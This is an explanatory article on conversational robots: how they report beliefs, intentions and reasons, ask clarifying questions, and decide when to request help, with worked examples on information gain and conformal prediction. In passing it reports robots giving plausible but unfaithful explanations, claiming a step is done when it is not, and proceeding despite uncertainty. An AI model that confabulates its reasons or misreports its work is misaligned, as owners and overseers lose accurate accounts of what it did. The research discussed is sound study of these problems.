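# Robots that ask clarifying questions and report their own beliefs, intentions and reasons

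## How robots that talk about themselves are built, and what people ask them

Conversational robots carry out physical tasks and exchange speech or text with the people around them. They are a type of embodied agent, a system that perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body. Much of what such a robot has to communicate is self-report, such as what its cameras picked up, what it is about to do, or why it stopped halfway. Simple self-reports were possible by about 1970, when a person could type a question to a simulated robot arm and get an answer about the blocks it had moved. Robots in 2026 produce self-reports with large neural networks, and how reliable these reports are depends heavily on how the builders connected the part that talks to the part that moves.

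Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "put the mug away". Two mugs are by the sink, a blue one and a white one with some coffee left in it, and the cupboard is shut. Even this small job can require seven kinds of utterance from the robot.

| Utterance | Example | What decides whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "The blue mug or the white one?" | Neither true nor false; it is useful if the answer changes what the robot does |
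| Help request | "I can't open the cupboard. Could you?" | Whether the robot really cannot, or should not, go on alone |
| Report of perception | "I can see two mugs by the sink." | What the cameras registered, and what was by the sink |
| Report of belief | "I think the white mug still has coffee in it." | What the robot's internal state holds, even if the mug is empty |
| Report of intention | "I'm going to put the blue mug on the top shelf." | The plan that is steering the arm |
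| Report of a reason | "I left the white mug because it wasn't empty." | The process that led to the choice |
| Report of a feeling | "I enjoy tidying up." | Disputed |

A robot's explanation can be true of the world but wrong about why the robot acted. For example, a robot might put away a blue mug, leave a white one, and explain that the white one wasn't empty. The white mug may indeed have coffee in it, but the robot may have left it only because its vision system missed it against white tiles. The explanation is then plausible, in that it convinces a listener, but not faithful, because it doesn't reflect the process that produced the action. Researchers call a sincere-sounding account made up from what seems likely a confabulation.

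Whether a robot can do better than that depends on its design. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, divide a robot agent's work into perceiving, anticipating, planning, acting and verifying the outcome. They note that one model may do several of these jobs, or several models may share one. Most talking robots use one of three arrangements, and the answer to "why did you leave the white mug?" comes from a different source in each.

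### A planner with explicit goals and beliefs

The oldest design stores the robot's knowledge as symbols that a person can read. A program called a planner has a list of facts (the blue mug is on the counter, the cupboard is shut), a goal (the blue mug is in the cupboard) and a list of actions, each with its conditions and effects. For example, the robot can open the cupboard only if its gripper is empty, and it can place the mug only if the cupboard is open and the mug is in its gripper. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the facts to the goal, which in this case is to open the cupboard, grasp the mug and place it inside. A separate controller turns each step into motion.

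The robot then answers a question mostly by looking things up. The stored facts serve as its beliefs and the remaining steps as its intentions. Its reason for opening the cupboard is the later step that requires the cupboard to be open, and a fill-in-the-blank template can turn that step into a sentence.

Newer systems often use a large language model to phrase their explanations. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues that stores the robot's execution log, a time-stamped record of what it sensed, decided and did, in a searchable database. When a person asks for an explanation, a language model retrieves the relevant entries and summarises them. LeMasurier and colleagues compared explanations from a language model with templated ones, using a robot controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching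 set of checks and actions that the robot works through repeatedly.

The symbols can still be wrong, since a vision system has to supply them. The robot can also describe only the things its engineers gave a symbol. If nobody wrote one for "contains coffee", the robot can't use that fact in its plan or include it in an honest explanation of the plan. A language model added on top could mention the coffee anyway, so the robot could give a made-up explanation even when its records are accurate.

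### One model to talk, another to move

Many newer robots learn their movements from recordings instead. They usually use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that engineers take a vision-language model, which has already learned from internet data to produce text about images, and train it further to predict a robot's next movement. The model outputs tokens, the small units in which language models handle text, so the engineers divide the range of each dimension of movement into 256 bins and assign a token to each bin. OpenVLA, an open-source example, outputs seven tokens per step, which control the arm but contain nothing that a person could read as a belief or a reason.

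One remedy is to use a second model to handle the conversation. Google DeepMind released a family of models built this way on 30 July 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Gemini Robotics 2 is the VLA, and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own hardware. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is an embodied reasoning model, meaning a vision-language model that plans, talks to people and calls on a VLA or another controller to move the robot. The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether the reasoning model requests human help when it is uncertain.

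Developers declare the VLA to the reasoning model, ER 2, as a tool, just as they might declare a web search (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). ER 2's model card lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output (Google DeepMind, 2026, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*). If someone told the robot to put the mug away, ER 2 would work out which mug and which cupboard, then write an instruction such as "put the blue mug in the cupboard". The VLA, which is separate from the model that talks, receives that sentence along with the camera images and produces the motion.

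Hansen and Xu report that Google DeepMind evaluated ER 2 with a real VLA, with a simulated one, and with a human operator moving the robot by remote control. The talking model can do its job in all three cases, which illustrates its separation from whatever controls the robot's movements. If someone asked it in the third case why the gripper took the mug by the rim, the true answer would be the operator's reason.

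Much the same is true when a VLA takes the operator's place. The reasoning model issued the instruction, so it has a sound basis for reporting what it asked for. But unless the builders pass information back from the VLA, the reasoning model can only infer how the arm carried out the instruction by watching the video. It does that with mixed success. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy at finding the moment when a key event occurs, but 57.4% at placing a video frame in the right fifth of a task's progress.

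The Gemini Robotics Team's technical report on the 2025 generation, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), separates planning failures from movement failures. The whole system failed 22% of the time on long tasks. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, failed movements for another 9, and ending a step too early or too late for the remaining 4. In a movement failure the instruction was fine, so a robot that described its plan would describe something its arm never did. Ending a step too early could easily lead a robot to say "I've put the mug away" when it hasn't. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined, only three explicitly assess whether an agent verifies its outcomes.

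The owner sees none of this and hears one voice saying "I". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* product page presents the two models as specialists that operate as one system, and advertises that the robot can explain its approach while it acts.

The division of labour continued after the July release. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a new VLA on 10 November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes trials at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany in which the embodied reasoning model handled a humanoid robot's workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled its arms and hands. The robot sorted loose metal brackets into containers with a 96% success rate, but the project is still a proof of concept.

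### One model that writes, then moves

The other remedy is to have the VLA itself write before it moves. Zawalski, Chen and their co-authors named the result embodied chain of thought: text about the scene and the plan that a robot model produces ahead of each movement. Their model writes six items in a fixed order. For the mug they might run as follows:

- the task, reworded: place the blue mug in the cupboard
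- the plan: open the cupboard, grasp the mug, put it on the shelf
- the current subtask: grasp the mug
- the next small movement: move left
- the position of the gripper in the image
- the name and outline box of every object in view

The network generates the seven movement tokens after this text. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the text could affect the movement. Zawalski and colleagues found that training OpenVLA this way raised its success rate on difficult generalisation tasks by 28 percentage points, with no additional robot recordings. People could also correct the robot by editing the text.

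The model's training data consisted of recordings of people steering an arm by remote control, and nobody had noted down why they moved as they did. The researchers had other AI models add the reasons afterwards. They gave Gemini 1.0, a language model, the instruction, a description of the scene and the movements the arm had made, and it wrote a plan with a short explanation of each step. The robot model therefore learned to produce the sort of reason that a language model would give for a movement that has already happened. Such reasons may well be correct, but they are guesses about human operators, and the training does not guarantee that they describe the network's own processing.

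Writing everything out takes about 350 tokens per step instead of seven, which slows the robot down. One way to speed it up is to keep the same plan for several steps and update only the lower-level items. A person who reads the plan may then see one that is a few steps old.

Later models differ in how closely they link reasoning to action. Lumo-1, from the Astribot Team's *Mind to Hand* (2025), combines the two in a single model and adds a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make them more consistent with each other, which suggests that they do not become consistent on their own. *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026) describes ZR-0, whose language part learns to write a chain of thought, while a mask prevents the part that generates movements from reading it. In use, the robot skips the text with no loss of performance.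 It completed an average of 97.8% of tasks on LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a single arm.

ZR-0 makes that 28-point gain harder to interpret. Learning to write about a scene can improve a network's internal representation of the scene, and this can improve the robot's movements even if the text has no effect while the robot is acting. Higher success rates therefore cannot show that a robot moves as it does because of what it wrote. Testing this requires experiments that change the text and check whether the arm moves differently.

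The two remedies can also be used together. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the VLA can write running notes while the reasoning model directs it. In one recorded run, a humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. In its next note, the VLA wrote that it should pick the bottle up with the left hand. Such a robot has two descriptions of the same movement, one from each model, which may disagree.

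### What people want to ask

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 100 participants online and collected 1,893 questions that people might ask a household robot. The participants saw scenes from a pool of 22. Fifteen were videos, averaging 35 seconds, which the researchers cut from public demonstrations by companies and laboratories. The other seven were written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each scene, a participant wrote two questions about the events shown and two broader ones about the robot's task and behaviour, then rated how important it was that a robot could answer each.

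The researchers then sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. The table gives each category's share of the questions, with an invented question about the mug as an example.

| Category | Share | For the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | Which shelf did you put it on? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you wash it as well? |
| Assessment of itself or the task | 10.7% | Was the cupboard hard to open? |
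| Why | 9.8% | Why did you leave the white one? |
| State of the environment | 8.1% | Is there room for more mugs? |
| Time | 6.5% | How long did that take? |
| How did you know | 6.4% | How could you tell it was clean? |
| Mental state | 6.2% | Do you think the white one is mine? |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What would you do if the handle came off? |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | How did you choose the shelf? |
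| Future actions | 4.3% | Are you doing the plates next? |
| Technical details | 2.7% | Does your battery need charging? |

Research on explainable robots has concentrated on why-questions, which make up less than a tenth of the total. That share somewhat understates people's interest in what lies behind an action, because they also ask how the robot knew something or how it decided. Together, these three categories make up 21.6% of the questions, about the same share as questions about execution details. In the mental-state category, 58 questions were about the robot's understanding or beliefs and 38 were about its emotions, which many people think a machine should not express.

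People most often ask robots for plain facts, which a robot can give only if someone has set it up to keep them. To say which shelf it put the mug on, a robot needs an execution log, and a VLA that outputs only movement commands doesn't keep one unless its builders add it. For questions about abilities, Wachowiak and colleagues suggest either a hand-written list or a model that predicts which tasks the robot can manage. To answer a question about the state of the kitchen, the robot may have to go and look. The researchers warn that without such data, a language model may confabulate.

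How often people ask a type of question is a poor guide to how much they care about the answer. Questions about potential issues made up only 6.1% of the total but received the highest importance rating, an estimated 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 5. Why-questions came second to last at 3.58, and mental-state questions came last at 3.53. Both gaps from the top category are statistically solid but not large, and no category fell below 3.5. Participants varied more in how high they rated questions overall (a standard deviation of 0.58) than the top category differed from the bottom one. People also rated only the questions they had thought of themselves. The low rating for why-questions therefore reflects interest in the reasons for actions like folding a shirt or putting eggs in a fridge, and it might be different after an accident.

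The 76 participants who reported little experience with robots asked more about execution details (23.3% of their questions, compared with 15.7% for the 24 participants with more experience) and the state of the environment (9.8% compared with 3.1%). The more experienced participants asked more about potential issues and how the robot makes decisions. These differences are only suggestive because the more experienced group was small. Experience did not correlate significantly with how important people found their questions, but a favourable attitude to robots had a weak, significant correlation.

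How people learned about the robot's work made a larger difference. After a written report, 36% of questions were about execution details, compared with 16% after a video. An owner who comes home to a tidy kitchen will want different information from the robot than one who watched it work.

The categories rest mainly on the judgement of the first author, who devised them from the questions and went through the whole set twice. A second person coded a sample of 96 questions and agreed on 79% of them. Corrected for chance, the agreement was a kappa of .77, which is conventionally considered substantial. Some of the disagreement arose because the questions were ambiguous. For example, asking a robot whether it can tell you if the forks are running low may be a question about its abilities or a request to count the forks.

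The study also has several limitations. Participants watched robots on a screen, had none at home, and saw each robot and task only once, so their questions reflect a first encounter. Most participants came from Western or English-speaking countries. The instructions asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself and ruled out small talk. The videos came from promotional demonstrations, which mostly go well, and only a few of the written scenes included a mishap such as a broken plate. People rarely appear in the videos except to watch or be handed something, so questions that arise when a person and a robot work together are probably underrepresented.

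## Clarifying questions: what is unclear and which question settles it

A robot asks a clarifying question to find out what a person meant or wants, such as which of two mugs to put away. A robot that makes a help request already knows what the person wants but needs someone to act.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty

Instructions can be unclear in several ways, and researchers have often used the same words for different problems. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate meaning for each of the three terms in its title.

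An instruction is ambiguous if it has two or more readings. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when there are several apples. The wording can also cause the ambiguity, as when SHRDLU, a dialogue program from about 1970, asked its user what "on top of" meant.

An instruction is vague if it relies on a concept without a sharp boundary. "Clean this table thoroughly" has only one reading, but there is no exact point at which a table becomes thoroughly clean. The robot can't list the possible meanings and ask the person to pick one, so it has to suggest a boundary, for example by asking whether wiping the table once is enough.

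A robot is uncertain when it lacks knowledge. For example, it may have to fetch a toy car from under a table without being able to see whether the car is there. It can resolve this uncertainty by finding out more, but asking questions won't remove uncertainty that comes from chance events, such as people walking across its path.

One instruction can combine these problems. In a room with several tables, "move closer to the table" doesn't specify which table or how close to get. A robot that asks only about the table still won't know where to stop. The boundaries of the categories are also unclear. Sun and colleagues call "deliver this glass to another room" ambiguous because there are many rooms, but the speaker may be happy with any of them, in which case the robot doesn't need to ask.

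The robot also has to work out who or what can supply the missing information. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) distinguishes facts that a robot could observe from intentions that only the user knows. The robot can look inside the white mug to check for coffee, but it can't see whether the owner still wants to drink it. *Active Clarification in Human-Robot Interaction via Object State Perception and Reasoning* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a bitten apple left on a table. In an imagined household, the mother would throw it away while the grandfather might keep it in the fridge, so the robot couldn't tell which to do from camera images alone, however good the camera.

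A robot may be able to guess a person's preference from what they have done before. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that compares the tasks someone does alone with the tasks they hand over to the robot. In the paper's example, a university receptionist tends to ask for help with tasks that involve walking, so when the receptionist says "assist the student", the robot suggests escorting the student to the washroom. The user then only has to accept or reject the suggestion.

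### Choosing a question by information gain

Suppose someone asks a robot for a cup and there are six on the counter. Three are red, two are blue and one is green, and half have handles. The robot could ask about the colour or the handle. A standard way to choose is to calculate which question would reduce its uncertainty more.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If C is the set of candidates and p(c) is the probability that the person means candidate c, then the entropy is

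H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. When all six cups are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

Asking about an attribute *a*, such as colour, sorts the candidates into groups, one for each possible answer *v*. The uncertainty that remains afterwards is the average over those groups, weighted by how likely each answer is. The information gain is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

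H(C | a) = Σ p(v) H(C | a = v)

IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a)

The answer to the colour question is "red" with probability 1/2, leaving three cups and 1.585 bits of uncertainty. It is "blue" with probability 1/3, leaving two cups and 1 bit, and "green" with probability 1/6, leaving no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.126 bits, so the question removes 2.585 − 1.126 = 1.459 bits on average. The table compares it with two other questions.

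| Question | Cups left after each answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is it? | Red 3, blue 2, green 1 | 1.46 bits |
| Does it have a handle? | Yes 3, no 3 | 1 bit |
| Is it the green one? | Yes 1, no 5 | 0.65 bits |

The robot should therefore ask about the colour, then repeat the calculation with the cups that remain. If the answer is "red" and all three red cups have handles, asking about the handle would not narrow the choice further.

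This method assumes that people answer correctly. If each cup held a slightly different amount of liquid, asking for the volume in millilitres would in theory yield the full 2.58 bits, but hardly anyone could answer. Mistakes also quickly reduce how informative a question is. A yes-or-no question that splits the cups evenly yields 1 bit if people always answer correctly, but only 0.28 bits if they get it wrong one time in five.

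To take this into account, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, surveyed 1,200 people online. Participants looked at a picture of an everyday object, closed it, and ranked the object's features by how memorable and useful for identification they were. People ranked printed text first for books, drinks and snacks, and colour first for cups and bins. Size came last for every type of object.

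In their system, a vision-language model lists the candidate objects and describes the colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations of each. The system calculates each feature's information gain and chooses the feature with the highest, using the survey ranking to break ties. The vision-language model then writes a question about that feature, such as "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?"

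The researchers built a set of 120 scenes on a university campus and recruited people online to answer questions about them. Each participant saw three questions about a scene. One came from the system, Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote another freely, and for the third Gemini had to choose a single feature itself. Gemini then used the participant's answer to find the object.

| Source of the question | Found the right object | Average rank for ease (1 is easiest) |
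|---|---|---|
| System with information gain and survey ranking | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| Gemini, choosing one feature | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Gemini, writing freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |

The system did best on both measures, but it's unclear how much choosing easier questions contributed, because the experiment didn't include a version that used information gain alone. The system uses ease only to break ties, so it would still ask about size if size had the highest information gain. Easier questions also aren't always better, since Gemini's free questions were the hardest to answer but led to the right object more often than its single-feature questions.

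The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. In the book example, both the system and Gemini asked about colour, but only the system's question listed the colours. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers left out objects that the vision model missed and chose scenes where one good question was enough.

### Questions that change what the robot does

An informative question that is easy to answer can still waste time. Suppose the robot is putting all six cups on the same shelf. Asking which one is the owner's favourite could remove 2.58 bits of uncertainty about the owner without changing where any cup goes.

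*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) rates a question by how much its answer should improve the outcome. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to write several guesses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the answers the user might give, updates the weights, and estimates how good the best action would then be. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the expected result of acting straight away.

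The researchers tested REVOIR on a text simulation of household cooking, in which users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when given examples of other users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. A policy of always asking also did about 6 percentage points worse than REVOIR, so extra questions don't guarantee a better result.

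A separate test on ambiguous factual questions also compared REVOIR with a version that used information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two were about equally accurate when the assistant's first answer was final, but REVOIR asked fewer questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on corrections and asked less. That would be sensible for a robot whose mistakes can be corrected, such as bringing the wrong cup, but not for one whose mistakes can't, such as pouring away somebody's coffee. Language models played the users throughout. REVOIR also evaluates questions one at a time, so it could miss a pair that is useful only together.

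### Looking before asking

Unlike a chatbot, a robot can move and look again. If someone asks for the box with an "A" on top and something is covering part of the lid, the robot can move its camera instead of interrupting them with a question.

Liu and Yang tested this with a robot arm that carries a camera near its gripper. At each step, a vision-language model decides whether to get another view, ask the user a question, or select an object. They compared this method with three others that never moved the camera before choosing. One picked an object immediately, one asked about a single candidate at a time, and one asked the user to choose between descriptions based on the first view. Each of the four methods had one attempt at each of nine tabletop scenes, making 36 trials in total.

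| What the first view lacked | Scenes | Look, then ask if needed | Ask about one candidate at a time | Ask the user to choose | Pick immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of a visible object | 5 | 5 correct | 5 correct | 5 correct | 2 correct |
| The user's preference | 2 | 2 correct | 2 correct | 2 correct | 0 correct |
| The requested object itself | 2 | 2 correct | 0 correct | 0 correct | 0 correct |

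Looking made the clearest difference when the requested medicine box was out of view, because the other methods could offer only the boxes already in view. In one scene, the user said yes to a garbled description of the wrong box, so users can agree to a wrong answer when the question leaves out the right one.

When the first view lacked only a detail, taking more views saved one question per scene but was no more accurate than asking. It took between one and 16 extra views. People may well find 16 camera movements to tell two volumes of a book apart more annoying than a single question, but the researchers didn't measure how long each method took or which one people preferred.

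Looking more closely can also improve a question the robot still has to ask. In the two scenes about preferences, a closer view let the robot read the names on three medicine boxes, and the user could then reply that they wanted something for stomach trouble. A method with a fixed camera asked about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern", and in one scene it repeated this question after the user had already named the medicine. The success rates for these scenes mean little, since Liu and Yang defined the correct box by the user's answer.

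The robot that could look still asked a needless question. When the requested medicine wasn't in view, it said so, but also asked which of two other medicines the user needed. It resumed its search only after the user repeated the name of the first medicine. The results are examples of what looking can do, but there was only one trial per method and scene, too few to establish how often it works.

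### Learning when to ask

Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to teach a robot when to ask. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated robot this way to fetch a particular object. The instruction might be to bring "the cup" when the home contains two red cups, two green ones and a white one. The robot has to explore to find the cups, and can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size.

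The researchers call their model a VLA, but it chooses from 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple, and doesn't control the motors directly. It earns reward for completing the task, reaching intermediate goals and asking useful questions. It loses reward for every step and for each question beyond a set budget, which is normally the smallest number of questions that could identify the object. The researchers gave a language model a full description of the home and told it the right object, and it worked out in advance which questions would be useful.

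The model needed a reward for useful questions to do well. A model rewarded only for completing the task never succeeded. Adding rewards for intermediate goals, but not for questions, raised success in unfamiliar homes to 34.9%, and the full set of rewards raised it to 89.8%. With the full set, success fell to 65.2% on tasks with new kinds of ambiguity, which needed more questions than the training tasks. A model that imitated successful examples succeeded 48.2% of the time in unfamiliar homes and 34.1% of the time on tasks with new kinds of ambiguity.

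The best model asked about 2.5 times as many questions as necessary, despite the penalty. The imitating model asked 1.5 times the minimum in unfamiliar homes and 0.8 times the minimum on the new kinds of task, where it often asked too few. Versions trained with larger question budgets asked more questions and succeeded more often. The simulated user never got tired or gave a wrong answer, so only the penalty discouraged the robot from asking too much, and the researchers had to choose the size of the penalty.

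Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) found in *When to Ask, When to Answer* that training can also produce a model that asks the right number of questions, at least in a simpler setting. They used text descriptions of objects from shopping conversations. A correct choice earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and each question lost 0.1. Guessing between two equally likely objects therefore scored 0 on average, while asking one question that identified the right object and then choosing it scored 0.9.

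Before it was trained to imitate an ideal questioner, a language model asked something in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else, and few asked for clarification. It would have scored higher by never asking. After the training, it asked in every ambiguous case and no others.

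Khebour and Krishnaswamy then froze that model and trained a small add-on to choose between asking and answering. The add-on learned to ask as long as more than one candidate remained. This works well when the model is given a list of candidates, as it was here, but a robot first has to find the cups and may overlook one.

Deciding when to ask and what to ask appear to be partly separate skills. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a language model trained with a separate reward for each. When trained without the reward for asking at the right time, the model missed many ambiguous requests, and about twice as many of its questions failed. In some of these failures, it asked a question and then answered it itself.

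General-purpose models also differ widely in how readily they ask. In tests of software agents, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A robot may therefore ask more or less often after its manufacturer replaces the underlying model. Engineers can set an explicit threshold for asking, for instance with conformal prediction, a statistical method.

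### What a question implies

A clarifying question can mislead even though it is neither true nor false. "The blue mug or the white one?" implies that the robot will put away whichever mug the person chooses. The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation helps explain why. Listeners assume that cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information, and the choice would be irrelevant to a robot that was going to refuse anyway.

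Asking for clarification becomes a problem when the instruction is unethical. Many dialogue systems ask as soon as they find two possible meanings, before any other part of the robot checks whether the action is acceptable. If someone tells such a robot to punch a student, it may ask which student, even if it would never punch anyone.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested how people react to this kind of question. Their 58 online participants watched a video introducing Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over a computer, and how permissible Pepper would think it was. Most considered knocking one over clearly wrong and expected Pepper to agree.

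Half the participants then saw a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer" and Pepper ask whether to knock over the left or the right one. The others saw the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "knock over". Everyone then answered the two rating questions again. Compared with the "inspect" group, the "knock over" group shifted towards thinking Pepper would find the act permissible, and towards finding it permissible themselves. Both differences were about one standard deviation, which is a large effect.

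The evidence for these differences was strong, with Bayes factors of 331 for what people thought Pepper believed and 310 for what they believed themselves. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't, and researchers usually treat values above 100 as decisive.

However, the change may have come from the person's request rather than Pepper's question, since the request also suggests that knocking over a computer is acceptable, and the "inspect" group never heard it. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) addresses this objection with a later experiment, which also tested a remedy. All 80 participants saw a person ask Pepper to steal "the cash box". Pepper then asked whether to steal the green box or the red one in one group's version, and refused to steal either because stealing was forbidden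 in the other's.

People who heard the question were more likely to think that Pepper considered the theft permissible, with a Bayes factor of about 12,900. They also found the theft more permissible themselves, but the evidence for this was much weaker, with a Bayes factor of 18.7. Since both groups heard the same request, the difference must come from Pepper's reply. The question may have weakened people's objections to stealing, the refusal may have strengthened them, or both. The video ended before Pepper could refuse after asking, and neither experiment tested whether people later behaved differently.

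The remedy is to check every possible meaning before asking. The robot simulates each one in a copy of its model of the world, and rules out those that involve a forbidden action or that it can't carry out. What it says next depends on how many remain:

- If several remain, it asks the person to choose among those only.
- If one remains, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and begins.
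- If none remain, it explains why it can't do any of them.

Suppose someone asks for "the vase" when there is a plastic vase and a fragile one that the robot must not move. The robot says it will get the plastic vase and explains why it can't get the other. The person doesn't have to answer a question, but the robot might be wrong if they meant a third vase it hasn't seen. Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation when such a mistake would have serious consequences.

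They built the remedy into a robot system with explicit lists of forbidden actions and of the conditions each action requires. A reasoning model that directs a separate VLA has no list of what the VLA can do unless its builders provide one. Without that list, the model could rule out theft and still ask "The blue mug or the white one?" when the arm can't pick up either.

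## Deciding when to ask a person for help

A robot that can't pick up either mug needs a person's help, even if the instruction was clear. Usually the robot is likely to succeed but might drop the mug or put away the wrong one, so it has to weigh that risk against the trouble of interrupting someone.

### Comparing a mistake with an interruption

The simplest rule is to ask when the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the cost of asking. If p is the probability that the robot's action is right, L the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a question, the robot should ask when

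(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of L = 10 and asking a question causes a loss of c = 1, in whatever unit the owner cares about. If the robot is 80% confident in its action, the expected loss from acting is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it should ask. At 95% confidence, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it should act. Acting and asking have the same expected loss at a confidence of 1 − c/L, which is 90% here.

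This version of the rule assumes that asking always prevents the mistake. If people answer wrongly one time in 20, the expected penalty for asking rises to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the break-even confidence drops to 85%.

Help can also come too late. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore states that an agent should intervene, such as by asking, stopping or handing over control, when the benefit of doing so outweighs the drawbacks. A confidence threshold is the best way to apply this rule only if the benefit of intervening always rises with the risk, and sometimes it doesn't. When a mug is already slipping out of the gripper, the risk is very high, but asking a question won't save the mug. The robot needed to ask before lifting it, when the estimated risk may have been lower.

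The rule also depends on calibration, which is how closely the robot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a robot reports 95% confidence in cases where it is right only 80% of the time. It will act every time, with an expected loss of 2, when the loss from asking would have been 1. An underconfident robot wastes people's time with unnecessary questions. If it reports 80% confidence but is right 95% of the time, it will ask every time, with a loss of 1, when the expected loss from acting would have been 0.5.

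Engineers can check calibration by grouping a robot's past decisions by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. They need many labelled decisions, and the confidence has to cover everything that could go wrong. A language model may estimate quite accurately which mug the owner meant but have no information about whether the gripper can hold it.

Confidence can also depend on irrelevant details. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) found that when GPT-3.5 chose a robot's next step from lettered options, it was biased towards D and E and against A and B. Even a good confidence estimate doesn't help if the part of the system that chooses actions doesn't use it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* mentions a benchmark in which robotic agents showed a "yes-man" pattern, going ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically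 do.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Ren and colleagues developed a method called KnowNo that works even when the language model's confidence is poorly calibrated. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases in which the right answer is known. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot then goes through four steps:

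1. A language model reads a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score. Scoring the full sentences would distort the comparison, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.
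3. The program removes every option that scores below the threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose from those that remain.

To set the threshold, the engineers collect N calibration cases and label the right option in each. For case i, they calculate

sᵢ = 1 − (the model's score for the right option)

A high value means that the model gave the right option little confidence. The engineers then choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the N values from smallest to largest. The cut-off q̂ is the value in position

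k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In statistical terms, q̂ is the k/N quantile of the calibration values. The robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂.

With 19 calibration cases and a 10% error rate, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the 18th smallest value sets the threshold. Suppose that value is 0.7. The robot then keeps every option with a score of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If they score 0.8 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot puts it in the microwave.

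The method works because the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, so its value is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, it is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration value, and the robot keeps the right option. The probability of keeping it is therefore at least 90%, whether or not the model's scores are calibrated. For an error rate of 10%, the engineers need at least nine calibration cases. With fewer, k is larger than N, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask.

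The guarantee holds on average over cases like those in the calibration set. If 80% of instructions are clear and 20% are ambiguous, the robot could keep the right option in every clear case but in only half of the ambiguous ones and still reach 90%. The guarantee also does not apply to a different kitchen, where people may give different kinds of instruction.

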